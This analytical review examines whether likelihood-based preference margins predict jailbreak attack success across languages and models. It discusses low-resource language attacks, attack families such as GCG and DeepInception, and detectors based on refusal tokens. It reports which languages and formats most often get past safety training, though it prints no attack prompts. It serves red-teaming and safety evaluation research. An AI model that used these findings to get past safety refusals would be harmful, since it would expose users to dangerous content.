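Qwen's largest margin is in Swahili, where its ASR is 98%. Llama's two largest are in Bengali and Swahili, the languages where it is least safe. Gemma's English margin is still by far its largest, and its Swahili margin is second. An auditor who relied on this version would have learned almost nothing about which languages were unsafe, and would have been misled about Llama.

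Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is a mismatch with inference, when the model writes its answers using its own likelihoods and not the reference's. This objection seems sound, and it would hold even with a perfect reference. Because the adjusted margin measures a change, Qwen's 23.77 in Swahili means only that the raw margin rose by that amount on average, from a starting point the paper does not report. Training could have moved the margin most in the language where it began lowest.

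Their second explanation is that the base model is the wrong reference. A margin measured against the base model includes the effects of all later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, and those effects could easily differ between languages.

The third explanation is that the harmful answers are longer and the adjusted margin does not correct for this. The pairs are translations of the same texts, so this imbalance should exist in every language, and it would change the order of the languages only if it affected some more than others. That is plausible, because tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) often cut low-resource languages into more pieces. Zhao and colleagues don't report token counts by language, so readers can't check this from the paper.

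The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the two formulas differ both in the reference and in the treatment of length. Two combinations are missing:

| | No reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Total over all tokens | Not reported | Fails to track ASR |
| Average per token | Tracks ASR | Not reported |

If the raw margin in the upper left tracked the ASR, the reference would be the likely cause. If the adjusted margin per token in the lower right tracked it, the likely cause would be length. Anyone with the log-likelihoods and token counts behind the two published tables could calculate both margins without running a model again. Zhao and colleagues report that their training method works much worse without length normalisation, but an unnormalised margin could still be useful as a measurement.

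A study of general preferences, not safety, suggests that a better reference and a correction for length would not be enough to make the margin reliable in every language. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a Llama-3-8B model that had undergone DPO on English data and whose true reference was public. They scored each response by its reference-adjusted log-likelihood minus a penalty for length, and compared the resulting preferences with GPT-4o's. The two agreed 71% of the time in English but only 54% to 57% of the time in Spanish, Russian, German and French, none of which is a low-resource language. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

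Yang and colleagues then replaced the prompt with its English version, added an instruction to answer in the other language, and left the responses unchanged. Agreement in the four languages rose to between 61% and 69%, so part of the weakness came from the language of the prompt. Preference training in English had apparently not carried over fully to prompts in other languages, a problem that is not among the three Zhao and colleagues list. However, agreement with GPT-4o on general preferences does not show how well margins predict an ASR, and the samples were small, at about 100 pairs per language.

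The adjusted margin's failure also affects how much weight the length-normalised margin's success deserves. Zhao and colleagues had a prior argument for the length-normalised margin, taken from SimPO, so they did not choose it only because it fit. But they tried both formulas on the same eighteen combinations of model and language, and they cite the better fit as evidence for their choice. A fair test would need languages that were not used to choose the formula.

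### Who wrote the scored responses

Zhao and colleagues do not state where the safe responses in the measured pairs came from. For their training data, they had each model produce a refusal to the English prompt, paired it with the harmful answer from PKU-SafeRLHF, and translated both. The measured pairs may have the same origin, because the average English margin in Llama's training set is 1.58, the same as in the first table. In that case, only the harmful answers would come from the Llama-family models used for PKU-SafeRLHF.

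A model usually assigns a high likelihood to text it has just written. The English margin would have compared each model's own refusal with another model's harmful answer, while the margins in the other five languages would have compared two translations. This would enlarge the English margin for a reason unrelated to safety, and in Llama and Gemma the English margin is far larger than the margin in any other language.

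The advantage of self-written text can't explain the whole pattern, though. Qwen's margin is almost the same in Chinese (1.81) as in English (1.87), even though the Chinese refusals would be translations. The ranking also holds across the other five languages when English is left out, with rank correlations of −0.90 for Llama and Qwen and −1.00 for Gemma.

Translation may still distort the differences among those five. A stock English refusal can become a Swahili sentence that the model would never use. The margin would then be too small, even if the model often refuses in Swahili in other words. Zhao and colleagues compared translation systems of different quality when they trained models, but not when they measured the margins of the untuned models. A cleaner design would have each model write its own refusals in every language and have native speakers check the harmful answers.

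### The lack of replications

Searches of arXiv up to October 2026 found no study that repeats the comparison of margins and ASRs on newer models or in other languages. Zhao and colleagues tested a fourth model, the multilingual Aya-101, in seven languages, but published only its ASRs. Later work mostly focuses on their training method. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, also presents their paper as a training method.

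The behavioural half of the comparison has better evidence. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested the same three models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful prompts in each. They grouped the languages as high-, medium- or low-resource by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. From high- to low-resource languages, the refusal rate fell from 85.6% to 28.8% in Qwen, from 83.5% to 32.5% in Llama and from 94.5% to 70.3% in Gemma.

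The decline in safety therefore extends beyond the six languages and 100 prompts that Zhao and colleagues chose. Computing margins for all 23 languages would give a far more reliable correlation and show whether margins can distinguish safer from less safe languages within a resource class. The current evidence on that question comes mainly from Arabic and Korean.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, also looked for signs of safety without relying on generated answers, but their main measure is not a margin. They took the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and safe English prompts, then calculated how much of that difference reappears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Less than 10% reappeared in most combinations of model and language. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at about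 27%, but the figure for Swahili in Qwen2.5 was slightly negative. The results are consistent with the broader evidence of weaker safety in these languages, but they do not test whether preference pairs can measure it.

A newer Qwen model would be a particularly demanding test of the margin. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the ASR of Qwen-3-8B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, again with GPT-4o as the judge. The ASR was 97.2% in Swahili but only 21.8% in Bengali and 18.0% in Javanese, all of which they class as low-resource. Resource level alone can't predict the 75-point gap between Swahili and Bengali, so a margin that did would be a useful predictor.

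Results for the older Qwen2.5 give some reason to doubt that the margin tracks attack success across languages. Its margin is larger in Swahili than in Bengali, although its ASR is also 29 points higher in Swahili. Zhao and colleagues observed that the model often gives unrelated replies in both languages, and a margin that compares only a safe and a harmful response cannot account for those replies.

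## Does a small margin in a language show weak safety or weak language ability?

In languages with little training text, a model's safety training may carry over poorly, and the model may also understand and write the language poorly. Either weakness could shrink the preference margin and raise the attack success rate (ASR), so the correlation Zhao and colleagues found doesn't establish that margins measure safety. The margin could mostly be an indirect measure of how well the model knows the language.

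An auditor who reads a small margin as a sign of danger could overestimate the harm if the model barely knows the language, because its harmful answers may be useless. A model with weak safety but good command of the language gives harmful answers that people can use.

### What each explanation predicts

Poor language ability makes all text less probable, but this alone doesn't shrink a margin. If the average log-probability per token falls by 1 for both responses, the difference between them stays the same. Poor ability can explain a small margin only if it also makes the model distinguish less sharply between responses of any kind. In the extreme case, the meaning of the responses has no effect on the margin, which depends only on surface features such as how common the words are.

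Harmless control pairs would test this assumption. A researcher could pair everyday questions with a sensible answer and an irrelevant one, translate them, and compute the same length-normalised margin. For each language $L$, the test compares two ratios:

$$R_{\text{safety}}(L) = \frac{M_{\text{safety}}(L)}{M_{\text{safety}}(\text{English})}, \qquad R_{\text{control}}(L) = \frac{M_{\text{control}}(L)}{M_{\text{control}}(\text{English})}$$

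Llama's margin of 0.05 in Swahili is about 3% of its English margin of 1.58. A general loss of ability could account for the whole drop if the control margin also fell to about 3% of its English value, but not if it stayed at 80%. The control pairs would have to match the safety pairs in length, authorship and translation method, because these also affect margins.

The explanations also differ in what they predict about behaviour:

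| | Weak safety | Weak language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Margins on harmless control pairs | Stay close to their English values | Shrink as well |
| Responses that are not refusals | Mostly relevant and harmful | Often unrelated or garbled |
| Languages with equal general accuracy | Can differ in ASR | Should have similar ASRs |
| Harmful and harmless prompts inside the model | Can remain easy to separate | Become hard to separate |

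Zhao and colleagues published no margins for harmless pairs, so the most direct test is missing. Other studies provide evidence on the remaining three rows.

### Useless answers and harmful answers

The ASR that Zhao and colleagues used counts unrelated replies as successful attacks, so poor language ability raises it. If a reply must contain harmful content to count as a success, poor language ability can lower the ASR instead. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that the multilingual model Aya-101 refused 5% of harmful prompts in English and none in Yoruba, but its ASR was 60% in English and 25% in Yoruba.

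*TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak tests in African languages, separates these outcomes by labelling each response as refused, jailbroken or deflected. Deflected responses include failures of comprehension and off-target text. Switching from English to African languages mainly increased deflection, while the attack success rate rose in some models and stayed level or fell in others. Refusals also became less frequent, so a low attack success rate in these languages was not a sign of strong safety.

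*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) provides similar evidence. The language of the prompt, English or one of four low-resource languages, was significantly associated with whether a response was harmful, harmless or unrelated (p < 0.001). When the researchers combined the harmless and unrelated responses, the association was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.089). This doesn't prove that language has no effect on harm, especially since harmful responses were rare, with only one model, from DeepSeek, producing them more than 10% of the time in any language.

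One remedy is to split the ASR into two rates. According to *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), earlier work by Shen and colleagues reported the share of responses that were relevant and the share of relevant responses that were harmful. The second rate would be a better target for a margin meant to measure safety, because a margin that tracked only the first would be measuring comprehension.

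### General accuracy as a predictor

If language ability drives the failures, an ordinary knowledge test with no harmful text should predict them. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages on 200 requests from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench. They had GPT-4o label each response as safe, unsafe or invalid, and counted only the unsafe ones. They measured accuracy with MMMLU, a translated version of the MMLU knowledge test that covers eight of the ten languages.

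Across models and languages, accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.70 with the unsafe rate on plain HarmBench requests. This figure mixes differences between languages with differences between models, since a stronger model may be both more accurate and safer. Correlations within each model, calculated here from the published tables, remove the second kind:

| Model | Rank correlation of accuracy with unsafe rate, eight languages |
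|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.97 |
| GPT-4o | −0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.31 |

In several models, accuracy predicts unsafe responses about as well as the margin did in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Invalid replies don't count as unsafe here, so they can't directly inflate these correlations. For Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili, Zhao and colleagues measured an ASR of 98%, but Atil and colleagues found unsafe rates of 17% on HarmBench and 36% on AdvBench. Different rules for counting invalid replies probably explain much of this gap, though the prompts also differed.

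Claude Sonnet 4 does not follow this pattern. Its unsafe rate was highest in English and Swahili, at 6% each, and lowest in Bengali, at 1.5%. These rates are twelve and three responses out of 200, so the order of the languages is uncertain. Still, the model was less accurate in Bengali (79%) than in English (91%), and this did not make it less safe in Bengali.

Jailbreaks can reverse the relation. Atil and colleagues tried two methods, and with either one the correlation for Llama-3.1-8B changed from −0.97 to +0.83, so the languages it was most proficient in became the least safe. They suggest that a model needs some proficiency to understand an elaborate disguised prompt. With one of the methods, however, the correlation for Llama-3.1-70B was still negative, at −0.83. Language ability can thus make a model safer against plain requests but more vulnerable to disguised ones, and a predictor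 that mostly reflects ability would be unstable in the same way.

### Splitting failures into model, prompt and language

A more formal approach estimates several causes at once. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, adapted item response theory, which educational testers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the students are language models and the questions are harmful prompts. The probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

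$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big).$$

In the first bracket, $\theta_j$ is the model's general safety, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much safer or less safe it is in language $L$. In the second bracket, $\beta_i$ is the prompt's difficulty in English, $\gamma_L$ is a difficulty shared by all prompts in language $L$, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any extra difficulty this prompt has in that language. $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. English is the reference, so its three language terms are zero.

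The data were about 1.9 million responses to the MultiJail prompts in all ten languages, graded by GPT-5.2. The responses came from 16 closed models by five developers. Most models were run at four sampling settings, which made 61 configurations in total. To separate $\gamma_L$ from $\tau_{iL}$, Zhang and colleagues selected 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and held their $\tau$ values near zero.

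English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from Grok and all four from DeepSeek. On a second dataset, XSafety, it was the least safe for 22 of 53. Poor comprehension does not explain the Grok result. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and an audit found signs of incomprehension in only about 2% of responses. Removing those responses changed the rates by less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues read 300 responses from the configurations that were least safe in English and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages.

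In these models, language alone predicted very little. Predictions based only on each language's average unsafe rate had an AUC of 0.531, barely better than guessing. The full model reached 0.940, or 0.888 without the $\tau$ terms. When Zhang and colleagues withheld a whole language and predicted its results, the AUC was still 0.875. Much of the variation therefore came from particular models, prompts and combinations of prompt and language.

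Translation errors accounted for some of the most extreme $\tau$ values. For example, one MultiJail prompt about drugging a person's drink was translated as a question about stealing the drink. But measures of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American identity number, in 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values. The extra difficulty exceeded the shared offset for 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27% in the other languages.

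However, the decomposition doesn't separate weak safety from weak language ability. Zhang and colleagues call $\gamma_L$ the processing difficulty of a language, but they estimate it entirely from safe and unsafe responses to harmful prompts. A language that developers had neglected in safety training could produce the same value as one the models understand badly. The division between $\gamma_L$ and $\delta_{jL}$ also depends partly on assumption. Adding the same constant to $\gamma_L$ and to every model's $\delta_{jL}$ leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so whether a weakness shared by all models belongs to one term or the other cannot be determined from the data alone. Separating weak safety from weak language ability would require accuracy scores or responses to harmless prompts.

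### Recognising harm and acting on it

Researchers have used models' internal activations to study whether a model fails to recognise a harmful request in a low-resource language, or recognises the harm and answers anyway. Failed recognition would fit the language-ability explanation well.

*The Hidden Space of Safety* (2025) supports the explanation that models fail to recognise harmful text in some languages. It compares seven models before and after preference training and finds large differences between high- and low-resource languages in how the models represent toxic and harmless text. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026) finds that harmful prompts lie closer to the region of harmless prompts in low-resource languages than in English, and it describes the resulting gap as strongly correlated with the attack success rate (ASR). This "spatial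 margin gap" is based on distances between prompts in the model's internal representations. It doesn't use responses or likelihoods, so it is an alternative to the preference margin rather than a version of it.

The same paper reports that training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to close the gap brought ASRs near zero in low-resource languages while maintaining strong general performance. *LASA* (2026), which also ties safety training to internal representations of meaning, lowered Llama's average ASR from 24.7% to 2.8%. Neither result depends on the models first becoming fluent in the weaker languages. The results suggest that a model's language ability is often sufficient for refusal, even if the model has not learned to refuse in that language.

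Aziz and colleagues make this argument directly, with evidence from the three models Zhao and colleagues used. They computed a direction for harm as an average difference in activations, as Oppong and colleagues did, using ten high-resource languages. A prompt's harmfulness score is how far its activation extends along that direction. When they removed the direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful prompts in high-resource languages, so the direction affects their behaviour.

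The scores also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages tested. This held even in some cases where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts. But the scores were lower overall in these languages, so fewer prompts reached the level at which the model usually refuses. Aziz and colleagues conclude that in many failures, the model recognises the harm but doesn't act on it.

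They then built a correction that uses a small classifier to label each prompt harmful or harmless from its activations. The correction strengthens the harm direction for prompts labeled harmful and removes it for the rest. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language, refusals of harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Average accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Safety improved substantially without a matching improvement in ability, which is hard to reconcile with the view that poor ability alone causes the failures.

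Aziz and colleagues also report a "classifier margin", which is easy to confuse with a preference margin. It is the absolute difference between the classifier's score for a prompt and its decision threshold. Prompts that the model still failed to refuse after the correction had smaller classifier margins than those it newly refused, for example 0.276 compared with 0.551 in Gemma. The classifier margin is calculated only from activations on the prompt, without scoring a safe or harmful response, so this result isn't evidence for or against likelihood margins.

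The experiment may show less recognition than it appears to. The harmful prompts came from collections of harmful requests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so some of the separation could reflect topic or style. Accuracy on the MMLU version was also only 23% to 35% in the four low-resource languages it covers, where guessing gives 25%. Aziz and colleagues describe the failure as selective because the models seldom refused harmless prompts. But their judge normally counts a garbled answer as a non-refusal, so the low refusal rate doesn't establish that the models understood those prompts.

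### Minionese and the lowest-resource languages

A stricter test of recognition uses harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) wrote a harmless version of each of 385 AdvBench prompts, with the same sentence structure and similar length. They translated the pairs from English into 17 other languages, grouped the 18 languages into four tiers by resources, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

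With plain translated prompts, Llama's average ASR rose from about 8% in the first tier to over 70% in the third and fourth. Across all the prompt types tested, safety fell most between the second tier, which includes Arabic and Korean, and the third, which includes Hindi and Swahili. A language's resource level did not fully determine its ASR, since Swahili's was about 95% in both Qwen and Aya, far above the rest of its tier in Aya.

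Ifebi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to distinguish the harmful prompts from their twins. The AUC was at least 0.85 in the first three tiers, even for languages with high ASRs. This supports Aziz and colleagues, since topic and sentence structure are unlikely to explain the result. But in the later layers of all three models, the AUC for Yoruba and Zulu fell close to 0.5. The activations seem to still distinguish harmful prompts in moderately resourced languages, but not in at least some of the least resourced ones.

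The behavioural figures for those last languages, including Llama's 100% success rate in Yoruba, are hard to interpret because every response that the judge did not classify as a refusal counted as a success. Ifebi and colleagues excluded incoherent responses, but their filter checked only language, character encoding and length, so a fluent-looking reply unrelated to the request would pass.

### Margin and accuracy on the same languages

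These results suggest that weak safety and weak language ability both contribute. Poor language ability probably explains a good part of the failures in languages such as Yoruba and Zulu, especially where unrelated replies count as successes. But it cannot explain why Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili prompts in the tests by Aziz and colleagues while Llama refused 38.6%, because Gemma was less accurate in Swahili (28.9% compared with 34.5%). Gemma also refused more harmful prompts in Amharic, 72.7% compared with Llama's 9.8%. Safety training must carry over to these languages to different degrees in the two models.

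Whether the preference margin measures that difference or mostly follows ability is still open. None of the studies of rival predictors computed a likelihood margin, and Zhao and colleagues did not compare theirs with a measure of ability. Their results do overlap with those of Atil and colleagues, though. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B appear in both papers, and the accuracy table includes all six languages for which Zhao and colleagues published margins. Combining the two gives these rank correlations, which neither paper reports:

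| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin with accuracy | +0.81 | +0.89 |
| Accuracy with ASR | −0.81 | −0.89 |
| Margin with ASR | −0.94 | −0.89 |
| Margin with ASR, accuracy held constant | −0.83 | −0.47 |

The margin correlates closely with language ability in both models. In Llama it predicts the ASR better than accuracy does, and in Qwen the two predict it equally well. The last row shows the correlation between the margin and the ASR after controlling for accuracy. It is negative in both models, as expected, but with only six languages it would have to be below about −0.88 to be distinguishable from chance.

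Llama is less accurate in Arabic (45%) than in Korean (48%) or Chinese (53%), yet it has a larger margin and a lower ASR in Arabic than in either. In this case, the margin provides information about attack success that accuracy does not. In Qwen, however, accuracy correctly predicts a higher ASR in Swahili than in Bengali, and the margin does not. This may be because the ASR there includes many unrelated replies and so partly reflects language ability.

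## Do margins work across models and for single prompts?

Preference margins are a poor way to tell which of two models is safer, because their scale differs from model to model. They predict attack success for single prompts better than guessing, but not much better than searching the finished response for refusal phrases. The most detailed evidence on single prompts comes from Park and colleagues, who tracked the token margin while models responded to jailbreaks.

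### Equal margins, unequal safety

Two models with similar margins can have very different ASRs. Zhao and colleagues report a length-normalised margin of 0.69 for both Gemma in Chinese and Qwen in Korean, but Gemma's ASR is 9% and Qwen's is 21%. Language could explain some of that difference, but the ASRs also differ when both models are tested in Arabic, where Gemma has a margin of 0.76 and an ASR of 4%, and Qwen has a margin of 0.78 and an ASR of 20%.

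Their table allows 18 comparisons between two models in the same language. The model with the larger margin has the lower ASR in 11 of them and the higher ASR in six, and one is a tie. Qwen has the larger margin in all six failures. Margins rank Gemma and Llama correctly in every language, but in comparisons that involve Qwen they are right five times and wrong six times, with one tie.

Across all combinations of model and language, the rank correlation between margin and ASR is still −0.89, about as strong as within a single model. It is this strong because the languages differ far more than the models do, so an auditor could not rely on it to choose between two models.

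Tokenisers are one reason for the different scales. The length-normalised margin is an average per token, and models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens and Gemma-2-9B has one of 256,000. In the earlier example, a refusal averaged −0.5 per token and a harmful answer averaged −0.3, so the margin was −0.2. A second model might give each text the same total log-likelihood as the first model but split it into twice as many tokens. Its averages would be −0.25 and −0.15, so its margin would be −0.1, even though it is as likely as the first model to write each text. The raw margin avoids this problem because it uses total log-likelihoods.

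Models also differ in how sharply they concentrate probability on a few tokens. Dividing every logit by 2 flattens the probabilities but keeps their ranking, so a model that always outputs its most probable token would produce the same text. However, all its token margins would be half as large. Margins over whole responses would also change, though not by a fixed factor.

Finally, models typically word their refusals differently. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists "I cannot" as the typical opening for Gemma and Llama-3, and "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" for Qwen's chat models. Some models would therefore assign a higher likelihood than others to a stock refusal that starts with "I cannot", regardless of how often each model refuses. Using each model's own refusal would fix this, but the models would then be scoring different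 texts.

### Twelve combinations of model and attack

Park and colleagues tested their method, Temporal Logit Observability, on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B against three attack families: multi-turn context manipulation, GCG and DeepInception. Each of the twelve conditions paired one model with one attack family and used 60 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. The models always chose the most probable next token.

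Their token margin $S_t$ is positive when compliance words score higher than refusal words, so a high value should predict a successful attack. They recorded it before generation and at each generated token, along with the crossing time, which is the first generated token where refusal words score higher than compliance words. They ranked responses that never cross as having the latest crossing time.

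| | | Multi-turn | GCG | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | Mean margin before generation | 1.45 | 0.62 | 4.43 |
| | Mean margin during generation | −1.42 | −0.99 | −0.11 |
| | ASR | 5.0% | 8.3% | 55.0% |
| Mistral | Mean margin before generation | 4.51 | 3.14 | 3.04 |
| | Mean margin during generation | −0.31 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| | ASR | 5.0% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Mean margin before generation | 11.97 | 7.13 | 7.86 |
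| | Mean margin during generation | −0.12 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
| | ASR | 40.0% | 76.7% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2 | Mean margin before generation | 4.67 | 4.46 | 4.63 |
| | Mean margin during generation | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| | ASR | 18.3% | 33.3% | 38.3% |

The mean compliance margin measured before generation ranks the attacks badly. For Mistral and Qwen, it puts the three attacks in exactly the reverse order of their ASR. For Gemma, the attack with the highest margin also has the lowest ASR, though the three means differ by only 0.21. Llama is the only model for which the attack with the highest margin is the most successful. Across the twelve conditions, the rank correlation between this margin and the ASR is +0.28, while a reliable predictor would have a correlation close to +1.

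The margin during generation does much better within each model, putting the three attacks in the right order for Llama, Mistral and Gemma. For Qwen it swaps only GCG and DeepInception. However, by that point the model has written a response that a judge could label directly. Comparisons between models are also still unreliable. Gemma's mean margin for the multi-turn attack (0.47, with an ASR of 18.3%) is slightly higher than Mistral's for DeepInception (0.43, with an ASR of 80.0%).

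### Predicting the outcome of a single attack

Park and colleagues then used the same measurements to predict which of the 720 attacks would succeed. They compared the measurements with a keyword check, which looks for refusal phrases in the response. The last column of the table shows the average AUCs over the nine conditions with more than ten successful attacks.

| Predictor | All attacks pooled | Average of twelve conditions | Average of nine conditions |
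|---|---|---|---|
| Margin before generation | 0.680 | 0.705 | 0.65 |
| Margin over first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 | 0.67 |
| Margin over whole response | 0.758 | 0.750 | 0.68 |
| Crossing time | 0.784 | 0.679 | 0.66 |
| Keyword check | 0.748 | 0.702 | 0.66 |

The crossing time scores higher than the keyword check on the pooled data, although their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.750 to 0.816 for the crossing time and 0.715 to 0.780 for the keyword check). Averaged over conditions, the crossing time scores lower than the keyword check, while the margin before generation scores slightly higher and requires no generated text.

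Results vary widely between conditions. For GCG on Qwen, every measure performs close to chance, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.55. For GCG on Llama, the crossing time reaches an AUC of 0.987, but only five attacks succeeded. Two other conditions had just three successes each. Without the three conditions with so few successes, all five predictors have average AUCs between 0.65 and 0.68, too close to tell which is best.

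Even these averages may overstate how well an auditor could do without knowing in advance which direction a margin predicts. Park and colleagues state that they oriented each condition's AUC so that a larger value means stronger separation, and none is below 0.5. They may therefore have reversed the direction wherever a margin predicted backwards.

Pooling also lets a predictor score well by distinguishing models and attacks without distinguishing prompts, because only 6% of the 123,975 success-failure pairs behind the pooled AUC come from the same condition. Giving every prompt in a condition the same score, that condition's ASR, would produce a pooled AUC of 0.80, higher than any of the five predictors in the table. Nobody could use this score in practice, since it requires the ASR, but its high AUC shows why the averages over conditions are better evidence for single prompts.

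The sign of the margin helps predict whether an attack will succeed, but it is far from decisive. Attacks succeeded 55% of the time (263 of 479) when the average margin over the whole response was positive, and 9% of the time (22 of 241) when it was not.

Subtracting refusal scores from compliance scores substantially improves prediction when the resulting margin is averaged over the response. On eleven conditions, this average margin had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusal words alone and 0.518 for the compliance words alone. The two scores have a correlation of 0.979, and subtraction removes most of the variation they share. Before generation, subtraction barely helps, raising the AUC from 0.580 for refusal words alone to 0.598.

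The weak results for Qwen seem to come partly from the fixed English word list. Park and colleagues also built a predictor from a harm direction in the models' activations, like the one Aziz and colleagues used. Averaged over the three attacks, this predictor had an AUC of 0.728 for Qwen and 0.905 for Mistral, compared with 0.551 and 0.684 for the margin over the whole response. The activations therefore contain information about the outcome that the listed words do not capture.

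### Ranking prompts but misranking attacks

A margin can be informative about prompts within a condition and still put the conditions in the wrong order. Suppose a tester runs ten prompts with each of two attacks:

| | Successes | Margin of successes | Failures | Margin of failures | Mean margin | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 4.2 | 20% |
| Attack B | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 80% |

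Within each attack, every success has a higher compliance margin than every failure, so the AUC is 1. But attack A has a higher mean margin and a lower ASR than the other attack, so pooling the 20 prompts gives an AUC of 0.36, which is worse than guessing.

This happens because attack A raises the margin of all its prompts by 2 compared with attack B. Adding a constant to every margin in a condition changes the mean but not the order of the prompts, so the AUC stays the same. An attack's wording can cause such a shift by making compliance words more likely for any request, harmful or not. A longer conversation before the request could also cause one.

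Changing the words on the list also shifts the margin. Park and colleagues tried five versions of their list on 60 prompts with Llama. The mean margin before generation ranged from −2.61 to +4.00, so a margin of zero has no fixed meaning, and a threshold that works with one list, model and attack may fail with another. The margin's AUC stayed between 0.960 and 0.971, but these values are imprecise because few of the attacks succeeded.

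### Calibration against harmless prompts

Park and colleagues try to remove these shifts by calibrating each condition separately. They put 60 harmless requests into the same format as the attack and measure the margin on them as well. The position of the successful attacks relative to the harmful and harmless averages is

$$\text{RP} = \frac{S_{\text{success}} - S_{\text{harmful}}}{S_{\text{harmless}} - S_{\text{harmful}}}.$$

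Each $S$ is a mean within one condition, and $S_{\text{harmful}}$ includes both successful and failed attacks. A relative position of 0 means successful attacks have the same average margin as harmful prompts overall, and 1 means they have the same average margin as harmless prompts in the same format. For DeepInception on Llama, the margin before generation averages 4.43 on harmful prompts and 6.50 on harmless ones. The relative position is 0.35, so the average for successful attacks is about a third of the way from the harmful average to the harmless one.

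Calculating this once before generation and once for the generated text gives each condition two coordinates. DeepInception has nearly the same ASR on Llama (55.0%) and Qwen (58.3%), but the two conditions are 0.572 apart (95% confidence interval 0.237 to 1.026). Park and colleagues conclude that attacks with similar ASRs can succeed in different ways, for instance by changing the margin before the response begins or only during generation. In seven of the twelve conditions, the displacement from zero was statistically significant.

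The displacement shrinks by construction as the ASR rises. Since the harmful average contains the successes,

$$S_{\text{harmful}} = \text{ASR} \cdot S_{\text{success}} + (1-\text{ASR}) \cdot S_{\text{failed}},$$

and the numerator of the relative position becomes

$$S_{\text{success}} - S_{\text{harmful}} = (1-\text{ASR})\,(S_{\text{success}} - S_{\text{failed}}).$$

If successes and failures differ by 2, the numerator is 1.9 at an ASR of 5% but only 0.4 at an ASR of 80%. Park and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and present their coordinates as a complement to the ASR, most useful when the ASR is neither very high nor very low. A correlation between displacement and ASR is therefore weak evidence. The rank correlation across the twelve conditions is −0.74, but the formula produces at least part of it.

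Calculating the calibrated values requires knowing which attacks succeeded, so they cannot predict success before the attacks are run and judged. They are mainly useful for describing how a model failed after a judge has labelled its responses.

The harmless prompts show how strongly an attack format affects the margin. For DeepInception on Mistral, the margin before generation averages 3.04 on harmful requests and 3.10 on harmless ones, so it hardly separates them. Park and colleagues also tested a rule that stops a response if refusal words have not taken the lead within the first five tokens. The rule reduced the overall ASR from 39.6% to 13.1%. It never stopped the response to a plain harmless request, but it stopped 46.0% of responses to harmless requests in an attack format. Adding a condition on the margin before generation lowered this figure to 12.6%, but the rule then prevented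 fewer successful attacks.

### Refusal words as a stand-in for refusal rates

Many researchers estimate whether a model will refuse from the probabilities of its first token. Arditi and colleagues choose a set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens that typically begin a model's refusals, add up their probabilities and take the log-odds:

$$\text{refusal metric} = \log \frac{P_{\mathcal{R}}}{1-P_{\mathcal{R}}}, \qquad P_{\mathcal{R}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t.$$

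A value of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. Unlike the token margin, this metric compares refusal words with all other tokens, so it needs no list of compliance words. Arditi and colleagues used it to select prompts and to test changes to a model quickly. They note that the most accurate method is to generate a full response and check whether it is a refusal.

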